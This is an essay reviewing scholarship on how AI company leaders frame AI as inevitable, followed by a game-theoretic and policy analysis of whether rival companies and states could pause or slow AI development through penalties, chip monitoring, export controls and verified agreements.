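Scholars who study AI leaders have mostly used another concept, the sociotechnical imaginary. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect to reach through science and technology. They developed the idea to compare countries, such as South Korea, where the state built a vision of national development around nuclear power.

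*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays published by heads of AI companies in autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000), and finds the same four rhetorical moves in both.

Barkett calls one of them self-exemption, in which the writer criticises prophets and then prophesies. Amodei says he is "often turned off" by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading people to salvation, but he goes on to forecast the end of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett answers the objection that careful writers always hedge by arguing that a real hedge narrows the claims that follow it, and that Amodei's preface narrows none of them. This seems a little harsh, because Amodei also lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world and constraints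 from humans. Barkett grants that the list is a real analytical effort.

Another move, teleological naturalization, presents AI as the next step in a history already under way. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and then describes the "path" to the Intelligence Age. A path, Barkett points out, has a destination before anyone decides to walk it. He also picks out the three words "deep learning worked", which turn years of disputed research and enormous investment into a bare fact. (He calls the construction passive, which it isn't, but he is right that no person appears in it.)

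The evidence from Amodei is weaker. He writes that simple moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get humanity there sooner. His claim is about where moral intuitions lead, not whether anyone will build AI, and he stops short of calling even that inevitable.

In a qualified acknowledgment, the writer concedes a risk but moves on too quickly for the concession to affect the argument. Altman gives lost jobs one paragraph, where he writes that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. The comparison makes workers who worry about their jobs seem short-sighted.

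Implicit indispensability makes the company seem necessary without advertising it. Neither essay mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, and Anthropic's name appears only twice in Amodei's. Both writers use "we" to mean sometimes humanity and sometimes the company. Both describe problems, such as disease and poverty, that seem to need exactly what the company is building.

Barkett finds it telling that two rivals with such different temperaments wrote such similar essays, but both men were writing about the benefits of AI, for the general public, in the same season. Barkett chose a matched pair so that differences of genre would not confuse the comparison, which leaves him with nothing to compare the pair to. An optimistic essay by a professor who doesn't run a company might contain three of the four moves, and then we would learn from those three about optimistic essays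 and very little about AI companies.

### Fourteen texts, with a score for each

Pérez-Urbina used a larger corpus and a stricter selection rule. He defined an "AI executive elite" of 19 people: leaders of the five biggest generative AI companies and of Nvidia, partners in venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Musk and Zuckerberg. He looked for book chapters, opinion pieces and blog posts of at least 750 words they had published since 2017, and found 32. He then kept two texts by each of the seven people who had written most substantially. Four run or ran AI businesses (Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Google's Sundar Pichai), and three are investors (Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja). He excluded Musk and Hassabis because they had published nothing eligible.

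The doctrine in his title is an excessive trust in technology as the superior way to solve social problems. He coded each sentence that expressed or contradicted the doctrine, and each response to a concern about AI. He counted some codes double because he considered them more central or more forceful.

| Kind of sentence | Counts 2 | Counts 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses the doctrine | Technology drives progress; will bring utopia; has near-magical power; is always the answer; non-technical remedies matter less; a problem has a single definition | Efficiency comes first; social issues are technical ones; technical fixes give the best outcome; technology is objective; narrow solutions are preferable; quick adoption without scrutiny |
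| Answers a concern in a way that supports the doctrine | Offers a technical solution; dismisses the concern; minimizes it | Mentions other people's criticism; justifies the harm; refutes the concern; deflects it; reframes it as harmless |
| Counts against the doctrine | Offers a non-technical solution; contradicts a belief that counts 2 | Acknowledges a risk; contradicts a belief that counts 1 |

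Pérez-Urbina adjusts the counts for length, as a rate per 1,000 words, and calculates two scores:

adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller of pro and anti ÷ (pro + anti)

Suppose a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress and four that put efficiency first. Those are rates of three and two per 1,000 words, for a total of (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points. If the text's answers to concerns add 2 points, its pro score is 10. With an anti score of 5, its adherence is 5 and its balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. Balance ranges from 0 for an entirely one-sided text to 0.5 for one in which the two sides are equal.

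The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine and was fairly one-sided, but scores varied widely. Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* was almost pure advocacy, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned heavily against the doctrine. Ten of the 14 texts combined a utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13 of the 14, the author acknowledged a risk and then managed, justified or resolved it in a way that supported the doctrine.

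Pérez-Urbina also identifies a milder type, which he calls Benign Techno-Optimism. Its proponents expect wonderful things from technology, but they deny that progress is automatic and propose remedies such as laws and institutions. His examples are Suleyman's 2024 article *Containment for AI* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. He warns that this milder type could be a more sophisticated way for the industry to protect its central role.

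The published codes show that some of the counts mean less than they seem to. The code for technology as the driver of progress covers an "essential, primary, or inevitable" driver. A historian who thinks technology is the main cause of economic growth, but not an inevitable one, would still get the label. So the figure of ten in 14 is not a count of inevitability claims.

The figure of 13 in 14 has a different weakness because the pattern doesn't distinguish the most cautious texts from the most enthusiastic ones. Every author who admitted a risk showed the pattern, including Amodei, whose 2023 remarks were among the most critical in the corpus. The only exception is Andreessen's manifesto, which acknowledges no concerns. It is also hard to see what an author should do after naming a risk other than suggest a response.

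The scheme also gives one point towards the doctrine for refuting a concern, whether or not the refutation is correct, and two for proposing a technical solution, even where the problem is technical. Pérez-Urbina plans to build an AI tool that would detect the doctrine in near real time. He says this is no technological fix, but a strict coder might score it as one.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one, and Pérez-Urbina links this to a general shift from safety to speed after the launch of ChatGPT. Two texts per author are very few for a trend. Amodei's two, for example, are remarks on a safety policy and an essay on AI's benefits, so their scores would probably differ even if he had written them in the same week. Pérez-Urbina also warns that such differences may come from purpose and audience.

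### OpenAI, its critics and everyone else

Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025), in *The Power of Inevitability*, studied OpenAI through 44 texts, including the company's blog posts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails, patents, court documents, podcasts and long articles in magazines such as *Wired*. They find that OpenAI's leaders present the company as both the creator and the gatekeeper of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The leaders do this by drawing on four sets of worries and ideals: rivalry with China, freedom and openness set against the threat of superintelligence, the company's change from a non-profit to a business, and technology as the cure for global problems.

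Their best example is a 2023 post in which Altman and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence was "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They added that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Nieborg and colleagues conclude that the inevitability of AI is "less a statement of fact" than an object of desire. But Altman and his colleagues also gave reasons a reader could check, such as the falling cost of building such systems and the growing number of people trying. The conference paper has no coding scheme, and its corpus mixes what OpenAI said with what journalists wrote about OpenAI, so it is hard to know how many of the claims of inevitability came from the company.

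In *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024) examined a much wider range of material, with more than 1,200 items including company statements, scholarly papers, policy briefs, news and online posts. They argue that "supporters and critics alike" describe AI as unstoppable, and they trace the belief in a single line of progress back to European colonization of the Americas. They also call for people to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all. In this short paper, they don't count how often each group calls AI inevitable or explain how they chose the items, so it is better read as a historical argument with many illustrations than as a survey of how people talk about AI.

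In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analyzed one text from each of three camps that disagree about AI: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence will probably kill everyone; Andreessen, who wants to speed up AI development; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms to marginalized groups. Under the heading "Determinism vs. Agency", they examined whether each text depicted AI's development as inevitable or left room for people to shape it.

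Discourse studies found determinism in all three statements. MIRI treats catastrophe as nearly certain without a halt, Andreessen treats free markets as the only road to prosperity, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. But MIRI's and DAIR's forecasts depend on what people do. MIRI predicts disaster unless governments act because it wants them to act, and this is no more fatalistic than a doctor warning that an infection will spread without antibiotics. An inevitability framing would predict the same outcome whatever people did, so MIRI and DAIR are closer to a collective-choice framing in which the default outcome is frightening.

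The three texts also include nothing by the head of an AI company. The evidence about companies comes from the other studies and from *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which records industry witnesses telling senators that AI's development was unavoidable.

### How much depends on the reader

Two scholars analysed *Machines of Loving Grace* separately and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Barkett uses the essay as an example of making AI look inevitable. Pérez-Urbina puts it in his milder type, which he defines partly by its rejection of the idea that technology inevitably drives progress. They may have had different passages in mind, but their disagreement is a reason to treat a count by one reader with some caution.

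The usual safeguard is to have a second person code the same sentences without seeing the first person's labels, and to report how often the two agree. Pérez-Urbina discloses more than most researchers do by publishing his codes and weights, but he reports no second coder.

The two also discuss the same passage by Altman, in which humanity has "figured out how to melt sand" and ended up with AI. Both think it makes AI look like the natural result of thousands of years of progress. Pérez-Urbina notes that Altman uses cautious verbs nearby, such as "can have" and "can be", but thinks the "declarative mood" makes these possibilities sound inevitable or highly likely. Declarative mood is just the grammar of ordinary statements, so by this reasoning almost any forecast in plain English would count as a claim of inevitability.

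The wording of a prediction can show that the writer treats an outcome as settled, but not whether it actually is. For example, a demographer who writes that Japan's population will be older in 2040 uses a confident verb, names no one responsible and mentions no alternative, and she is almost certainly right.

None of these studies measures how readers respond. Barkett accepts that this limits his argument. An imaginary is supposed to be held collectively, so he describes the two essays as attempts to create one and doesn't claim that they succeeded. Tacheva and colleagues are less careful when they conclude that talk about AI "limits our collective imagination". A collection of texts cannot show what readers are able to imagine, and many people have campaigned to stop AI after reading that it is unstoppable.

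Readers can check the most dependable findings against the essays themselves. Altman's 2024 essay describes one age giving way to the next as if the change happened by itself, and neither he nor Amodei discusses rivals or investors. How much those choices matter is open to interpretation.

### After the calls to slow down

All of these studies came out before September 2026, when Amodei called for the field to slow down. Barkett's study is from February 2026, but the two essays it examines are from 2024. Pérez-Urbina stopped collecting texts in March 2025, and the latest OpenAI document that Nieborg and colleagues quote is from January 2025.

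Barkett's claim about foreclosure has held up least well. He wrote that the two essays leave out futures in which AI development "proceeds at a different pace" rather than arguing against them. By autumn 2026, a different pace was Amodei's main subject, and Altman and Pachocki had proposed an international body that could slow development. Qualified acknowledgment also fits less well now. Barkett's test is whether admitting a risk changes anything else in the text, and in Amodei's September essay it changed the main recommendation, even if critics find the slowdown far too small.

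Other findings hold up better. Both men still write as though somebody will certainly build superintelligence. Anthropic has also become more central to Amodei's story, and he no longer leaves its indispensability implicit. In 2024 he barely mentioned the company, whereas in November 2026 he offered its practices as an example for rivals to copy.

Nieborg and colleagues said that OpenAI was inviting regulation while trying to set the ground rules. Altman's 2026 proposal for an international forum fits that description, but it is difficult to think of a proposal that wouldn't, because a company's support for regulation can be read as an attempt to shape the rules and its opposition as self-protection.

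The turn towards caution is also a problem for Pérez-Urbina's explanation of the earlier turn towards speed, which he attributed to technical breakthroughs, commercial competition and rivalry with China. All three were at least as strong in autumn 2026, when Amodei and Altman were writing more about limits. Perhaps the breakthroughs had become alarming enough to encourage caution instead, which is roughly what Amodei says happened. If so, the same cause can produce opposite kinds of talk, and we can't predict which from the cause alone.

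### Strategy or sincerity

Some critics think AI leaders talk this way because it benefits them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) describes the warnings of Altman and Musk, who are racing to build the AI they call dangerous, as "politics masked as predictions". In his view, such warnings cast the builders as humanity's reluctant guardians, a manoeuvre he calls "neither accidental nor benign". That role, he notes, requires enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated power.

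The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of AGI gives AI a "veneer of inevitability" by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. The institute thinks this keeps money flowing into data centres and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already exists. Its argument is mostly about the effects of such talk, so it could be right even if chief executives believe what they say, because a sincere forecast can attract investors just as well as a cynical one.

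The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) defends the leaders' sincerity in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He rejects as clearly false three explanations for why companies warn that AI could be catastrophic: that they want to make the product sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to win rules that shut out smaller competitors.

One of his arguments is that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Some people have also risked money for their opinions. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares.

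Alexander also argues that the leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Finally, Alexander argues that the warnings would be incredibly dumb as corporate plots.

This is strong evidence that Amodei's fear of AI is real. It is weaker evidence about why he voices it when he does, since people can time a sincere warning to suit themselves. It has little bearing on whether AI is inevitable, because Alexander is defending the claim that AI is dangerous, not the claim that no one can stop it. His independent witnesses offer little support for the second claim. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the inventors of deep learning, began campaigning publicly in 2023, which suggests they thought something could be done.

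Barkett thinks the argument over motive overlooks the position AI firms are in. He sees no bad faith in Amodei's essay, and he accepts that talk of inevitability may also reassure investors. But he argues that any firm with the most advanced technology, a public commitment to safety, no settled regulation and enormous sums at stake will be drawn to the same story, because it explains why that firm should be the one to build something so dangerous. If he is right, neither replacing a cynical chief executive with a sincere one nor requiring disclosure would help much. He would prefer public forums where companies have to acknowledge their interests and argue for them alongside everyone else.

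Two essays cannot establish this, and Barkett concedes that imitation or shared market pressure may explain part of the resemblance. A better test would follow people as their roles change. The history that Alexander collects allows a rough version of this test for Amodei. His fear of superintelligence predates any job in the industry, so no such job created it. His view of the race has changed more. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race and hoped that companies could learn to cooperate. Within eight months in 2026, all while heading Anthropic, he both ruled out a substantial slowdown and called for one.

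## Whether AI development can be stopped or slowed

People who profit from calling AI unstoppable may still be right. That depends on how quickly the technology spreads, what rival companies and states want, and how well those rivals can monitor one another.

### The case for inevitability

Amodei has written that the creation of AI "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", a line that Faisal Hoque quotes in Fast Company Middle East's *What’s up with all the tech titan manifestos?*. Nobody can test that claim, because we can't rerun history. But there is a good, more practical case for inevitability.

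AI methods are hard to keep secret. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) describes how secrecy later did little to help OpenAI. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese lab DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has traced more than 16 million exchanges of this kind to three Chinese companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

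The rewards of developing AI are large, and many companies want them. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe explained how competition can make a technology hard to refuse even if nobody wants the overall result. A state that adopts a useful technology becomes richer or better armed than one that refuses. The state that refused must then adopt it too or lose markets, influence or a war. Over time, the societies that remain are the ones that adopted the technology. In Dafoe's view, a historian who studies one country over ten years sees people making choices, while someone who studies the whole world over centuries sees that competition removed most of those who chose differently.

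Dafoe's mechanism favours technologies that make their owners stronger. It gives no reason to expect states to adopt a technology that destroys whoever builds it, unless they misjudge the danger.

### A pause by one lab

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that a pause by one lab "is achievable immediately" but "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that is missing. An article in Lawfare also says that such a pause would accomplish little.

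This is narrower than a claim of inevitability. Anthropic says in the same post that AI's ability to build its own successors "is not inevitable". The company also expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* objects that Anthropic overlooks many possible effects of a unilateral pause. One such effect is that if followers learn from the leader, they slow down when it stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two countries. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because there is less and less left to copy.

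That helps Anthropic less than it would help the United States. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader, the follower catches up in 4.4 months. Anthropic's main American rivals are close behind it and have a lot of computing power, so they would probably soon pass it if it paused. It is less clear that nothing else would change, since governments and other companies might respond to the pause.

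A slowdown by one country can backfire. Gan finds that if the follower keeps racing, two rules for slowing the leading country's labs make that country less likely to cause a catastrophe but make a catastrophe more likely overall. One rule caps monthly risk, and the other makes labs wait before using new models for research, much like the wait that Amodei wants in law. Both rules cause most of their delay late in development, when AI is very capable and dangerous and the follower can catch up. This finding rests on one set of assumptions, but it shows why advocates of slowing down care so much about what rivals do.

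### Racing whatever the rival does

The race argument is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. The first number in each cell of the table is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B.

| First game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better by 1 either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

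In this game, the claim that "they will race whatever we do" is true, because A would race even if it were certain that B would pause. Persuasion and goodwill don't change the outcome unless they change the payoffs.

A penalty for racing changes the payoffs. If the penalty is 1.5, a country that races alone gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by pausing, and a country that races against a racer gets −0.5, less than the 0 it would get by pausing. Any penalty above 1 makes pausing the better choice in both cases. If the enforcers catch only half of the countries that race, the penalty has to be above 2, because a country will discount it by the chance of escaping.

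Governments can penalize companies in their own territory. When an American lab says that its American competitors would carry on without it, it is describing a situation that Congress could change. The race argument is harder to answer when the competitors are states, because no government has authority over them.

### Racing because the rival might

Two of the payoffs change if AI is dangerous enough that a joint pause is the best outcome for everyone, better even than winning the race alone.

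| Second game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, its expected payoffs are:

pausing: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Pausing is better when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose each country thinks the other is 80 per cent likely to pause. Pausing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so both pause and get 4. If something lowers the estimate to 60 per cent, pausing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. Both now race and get 2, even though each still thinks the other will probably pause.

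A claim that nobody can stop the race could itself lower the estimate. The claim would be false when someone first made it, because a joint pause was stable, but it would soon become true. The sociologist Robert Merton called this kind of claim a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour of its failure and withdraw their money.

Sociologists of expectations, who study how forecasts affect technologies, have found that forecasts also coordinate investment. For decades, chip companies planned around Moore's law, the prediction that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Each company expected its competitors to keep pace with the prediction, so it spent what it needed to do the same.

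Arbel and Tokson think talk of an AI race works in a similar way. When one country invests more to protect itself, the other sees this as aggression and invests more too, and each round of spending seems to confirm that the race was real. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) reports an example from a meeting in Shanghai, just after the White House had published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

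The effect of such talk is hard to judge. Intelligence agencies can count data centres instead of relying on speeches. According to Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One of the officials later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". The second game shows that talk of inevitability can start a race, but nobody has measured how much such talk has changed either government's estimate of the other.

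Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated the story of a race and an actual race as separate sources of risk. Either could make conflict more likely or encourage developers to cut corners on safety. They accepted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing its ambition to lead. If so, better language would remove only part of the problem. They still looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. In the second game, even a modest rise in trust can be enough to produce it.

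### How dangerous AI has to be

People who disagree about the AI race often disagree about which game describes it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher who founded the group AI Impacts, shows that the answer can depend on how likely AI is to kill everyone. Grace starts with an ordinary arms race, in which a side loses 1 unit by building weapons and takes 10 units from the other side if it builds alone. Grace then adds a chance that everyone loses 10 units if anyone builds.

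Grace calculates this for a 50 per cent chance of disaster, but the same payoffs can be used with any probability *q*. If its rival holds back, a side gets 9 − 20*q* on average by building and 0 by holding back. If its rival builds, it gets −1 − 10*q* on average by building and −10 by holding back. Building is therefore the better choice when *q* is below 0.45 if the rival holds back, and when *q* is below 0.9 if the rival builds.

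| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | If the rival holds back | If the rival builds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build | Like the first game |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build | Like the second game |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back | No reason to race at all |

These numbers seem to favour the race argument, because few experts think disaster is 45 per cent likely, but Grace points out that they are invented. She also notes that the loss from human extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If the loss in a disaster is 100 instead of 10, the first threshold falls from 45 per cent to about 8 per cent, which is within the 5 to 10 per cent that Grace gives as the median machine-learning researcher's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. The second threshold stays at 90 per cent, because holding back doesn't protect anyone if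 the rival builds anyway. With the larger loss, most of the range therefore falls in the second game, where the outcome depends on trust.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about the United States and China. Both would prefer that nobody build superintelligence if there is a real chance that it starts a war, escapes control or disrupts their own political systems. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more cautious. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and vary four other things: the gap between the countries, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. A race is hardest to avoid when the countries are nearly level and the winner's advantage is large. They think the conditions for a stable pause are limited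 now but improving as people take the risk more seriously. Their evidence for this is mainly open letters and opinion polls, which are a weaker guide to the views of the few officials who would decide.

Roussel and colleagues also find that countries are more inclined to race when they are sure superintelligence is possible. When they are less sure, even the leading country can't count on winning, and a pause becomes attractive under a wider range of conditions. A confident forecast that superintelligence is coming could therefore encourage a race even if the forecaster never mentions rivals.

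People also disagree about how much the leader in AI would gain. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI development has no endpoint and that any lead will be brief because knowledge leaks. The main exception would be if AI improved itself so fast that the leader stayed ahead permanently. In May 2026 they doubted this would happen, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns. By September, Amodei wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development. But faster development doesn't guarantee a lasting lead, since a competitor a few months behind would get the same acceleration a few months later.

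Two countries may also see the danger differently. Suppose A has the payoffs of the second game, but B thinks AI is fairly safe and has the payoffs of the first. B will race whatever A does. A knows this and races too, although it would have preferred to pause. Because one unworried country is enough to make both race, evidence about the risks may do more to bring about a pause than appeals for trust.

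Racing isn't always the best response, even to a rival who is certain to race. Grace gives an example in which unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and half the value of one side's safety research reaches the other. In this case, a side should work only on safety, even though it gives up its whole 50 per cent chance of finishing first, because the rival will then win with much safer AI. The result depends on the rival using the research, which a rival in a hurry might not do.

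### Whether anyone could check

Agreements need some way of catching cheats, and detection can do more than trigger a fine. Return to the first game, and suppose both countries agree to pause but to start again as soon as they catch the other racing. If B cheats and A notices in time, both end up racing and B gets 1. If A doesn't notice, B gets 4. With a probability *d* of timely detection, cheating is worth:

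4(1 − *d*) + 1*d* = 4 − 3*d*

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, and cheating is worth less than that once *d* is above one-third. Racing is still the best response to a country that is certain to race from the start. Good monitoring therefore makes the first game resemble the second, in which a joint pause is possible but not guaranteed.

This partly answers the problem, raised in *The Manhattan Trap*, that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. A fine would do little to deter a country that expected to dominate the world by cheating. But monitoring removes the chance to dominate, because the other side resumes development before the cheater can win.

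The time available for that response may shrink. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during a pause. A country that breaks the agreement in the second year therefore has more chips than it would have had in the first, and needs less time to reach the frontier. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months two years later. Deterrence is worth its cost only if the other side has at least 6.89 months to respond, so the agreement holds for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the first day.

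Gan compares this with Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is much longer than any of those figures, but the figures come from an illustration with assumed payoffs. The deadline exists because chips keep accumulating, so an agreement that limited the supply of new chips as well as their use would last longer.

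Chips are also the easiest part of AI to monitor. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on AI chips being expensive and specialised, on frontier AI needing thousands of them, and on their supply chain being concentrated. Its parties would locate existing chips, track new ones as factories make them, and monitor how they are used. Their methods would include checking power consumption, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

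Anthropic is less hopeful. It wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that their inputs have many other uses. Both views can be right, because it is easier to find a large data centre than to know what it is computing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and the draft treaty's inspectors would first have to determine which they were doing. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify complex agreements, but says that such systems took decades to build and that "We don't have that long."

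*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to track and control AI chips but excludes legal, commercial and sovereignty problems and ordinary consumer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists verification methods that will work later only if research on them begins early, so verification may become infeasible simply because nobody funded the research in time.

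Some foreign policy experts doubt the whole approach. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to artificial general intelligence and suggests new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes what Anthropic wants as an "extremely complex process" of arms control and concludes that the race can't slow down. That complexity is a reason to expect an agreement to be difficult, late or imperfectly enforced, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

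### China and the chip controls

The race argument usually assumes that China would carry on if the United States stopped. An article in Transformer questions whether China's government is pursuing the same goal. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government had also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the 2018 paper with Cave and co-authored the research behind the article, now calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction".

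Some Chinese companies do say they want to build general AI, as Alibaba's roadmap shows, and governments can change their plans faster than they can build data centres. The evidence weakens the claim that China is already racing for superintelligence, but it doesn't show what China would do if American companies stopped and China could take the lead. Grace argues that if only fear of China keeps the United States from agreeing to slow down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so.

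The US government already acts on the assumption that governments can affect the pace of AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China to hold back its AI. Companies and officials have since disagreed about whether the controls are wise. Nvidia calls them "misguided", while Mowshowitz notes that Amodei is backing three bills to tighten them (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). If export controls can slow China's AI development, then AI development isn't unstoppable, and the US government can also restrict chips at home.

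Export controls both help and hurt the chances of an agreement. They preserve the lead that Amodei's case for slowing down depends on, and they give the United States time to respond if China cheats. Gan's model supports this, since a follower in the model takes longer to catch up when it does less research of its own or has less access to the leader's discoveries. But the controls also give China a reason to think that the United States wants to win rather than pause, and a reason to build a chip industry that no treaty partner controls.

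In May 2026 the two governments were considering official discussions about AI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Transformer cites. By the autumn the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline wouldn't limit anyone's research or verify anything, but it could give each side some experience of the other telling the truth about an accident, which could raise *p* in the second game.

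### Inevitable in the end and inevitable now

Falling costs are the best reason to think that somebody will eventually build very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that restraint by all the powerful developers "just delays this time limit", and that only a worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would remove it.

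The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general version of this idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He conjectured that people will obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. The conjecture is conditional and sets no date. Penicillin shows how much the date can matter. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but Grace recounts that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. Even a discovery that is bound to come can be a decade late simply because few people are working on it.

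Hoque similarly separates weak inevitability, the claim that existing AI isn't going away, from strong inevitability, the claim that superintelligence, enormous data centres and rapid use of AI throughout the economy are also certain. He says the manifestos move from the first claim to the second, although the developments in the second depend on chips, energy, land, capital and customers. He also suggests that leaders wouldn't write manifestos about something inevitable, any more than people write them about the sunrise. That argument is weaker, since people publish warnings about floods they can't prevent.

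A temporary delay can be worthwhile. Grace thinks that a huge effort might gain only a couple of years, but notes that relations between countries and public opinion can change a great deal in that time, and that safety research would continue. Yudkowsky's objection still matters, because a delay that nobody uses only postpones the danger. Some of the time gained may also be lost. In Gan's model, a lab accumulates chips while it pauses, so it has more computing power at every later stage and moves faster when it restarts.

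The most defensible version of the inevitability claim is therefore that the technology will arrive eventually, if research continues and no lasting worldwide controls appear. This is still a forecast, and nobody has shown that such controls are impossible. The claim that nobody can change the pace is false as a general statement. Export controls, domestic law and a verified agreement could each slow some developers, though it is unclear how much of that slowing rivals would undo. A single company that says it can't stop the others is usually right, but the same claim would be much weaker coming from the American and Chinese governments together.

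AI's effects are a separate matter from whether its development can be stopped or slowed. Hoque points out that decisions about how employers use a model go through procurement departments, IT budgets and company boards.

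## What each framing does to responsibility, and what companies then did

### Blame and duty

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who was responsible for the safety of his ship, but got drunk every night of the voyage and was responsible for its loss. The first "responsible" refers to a duty about the future, and the second to blame for what he did.

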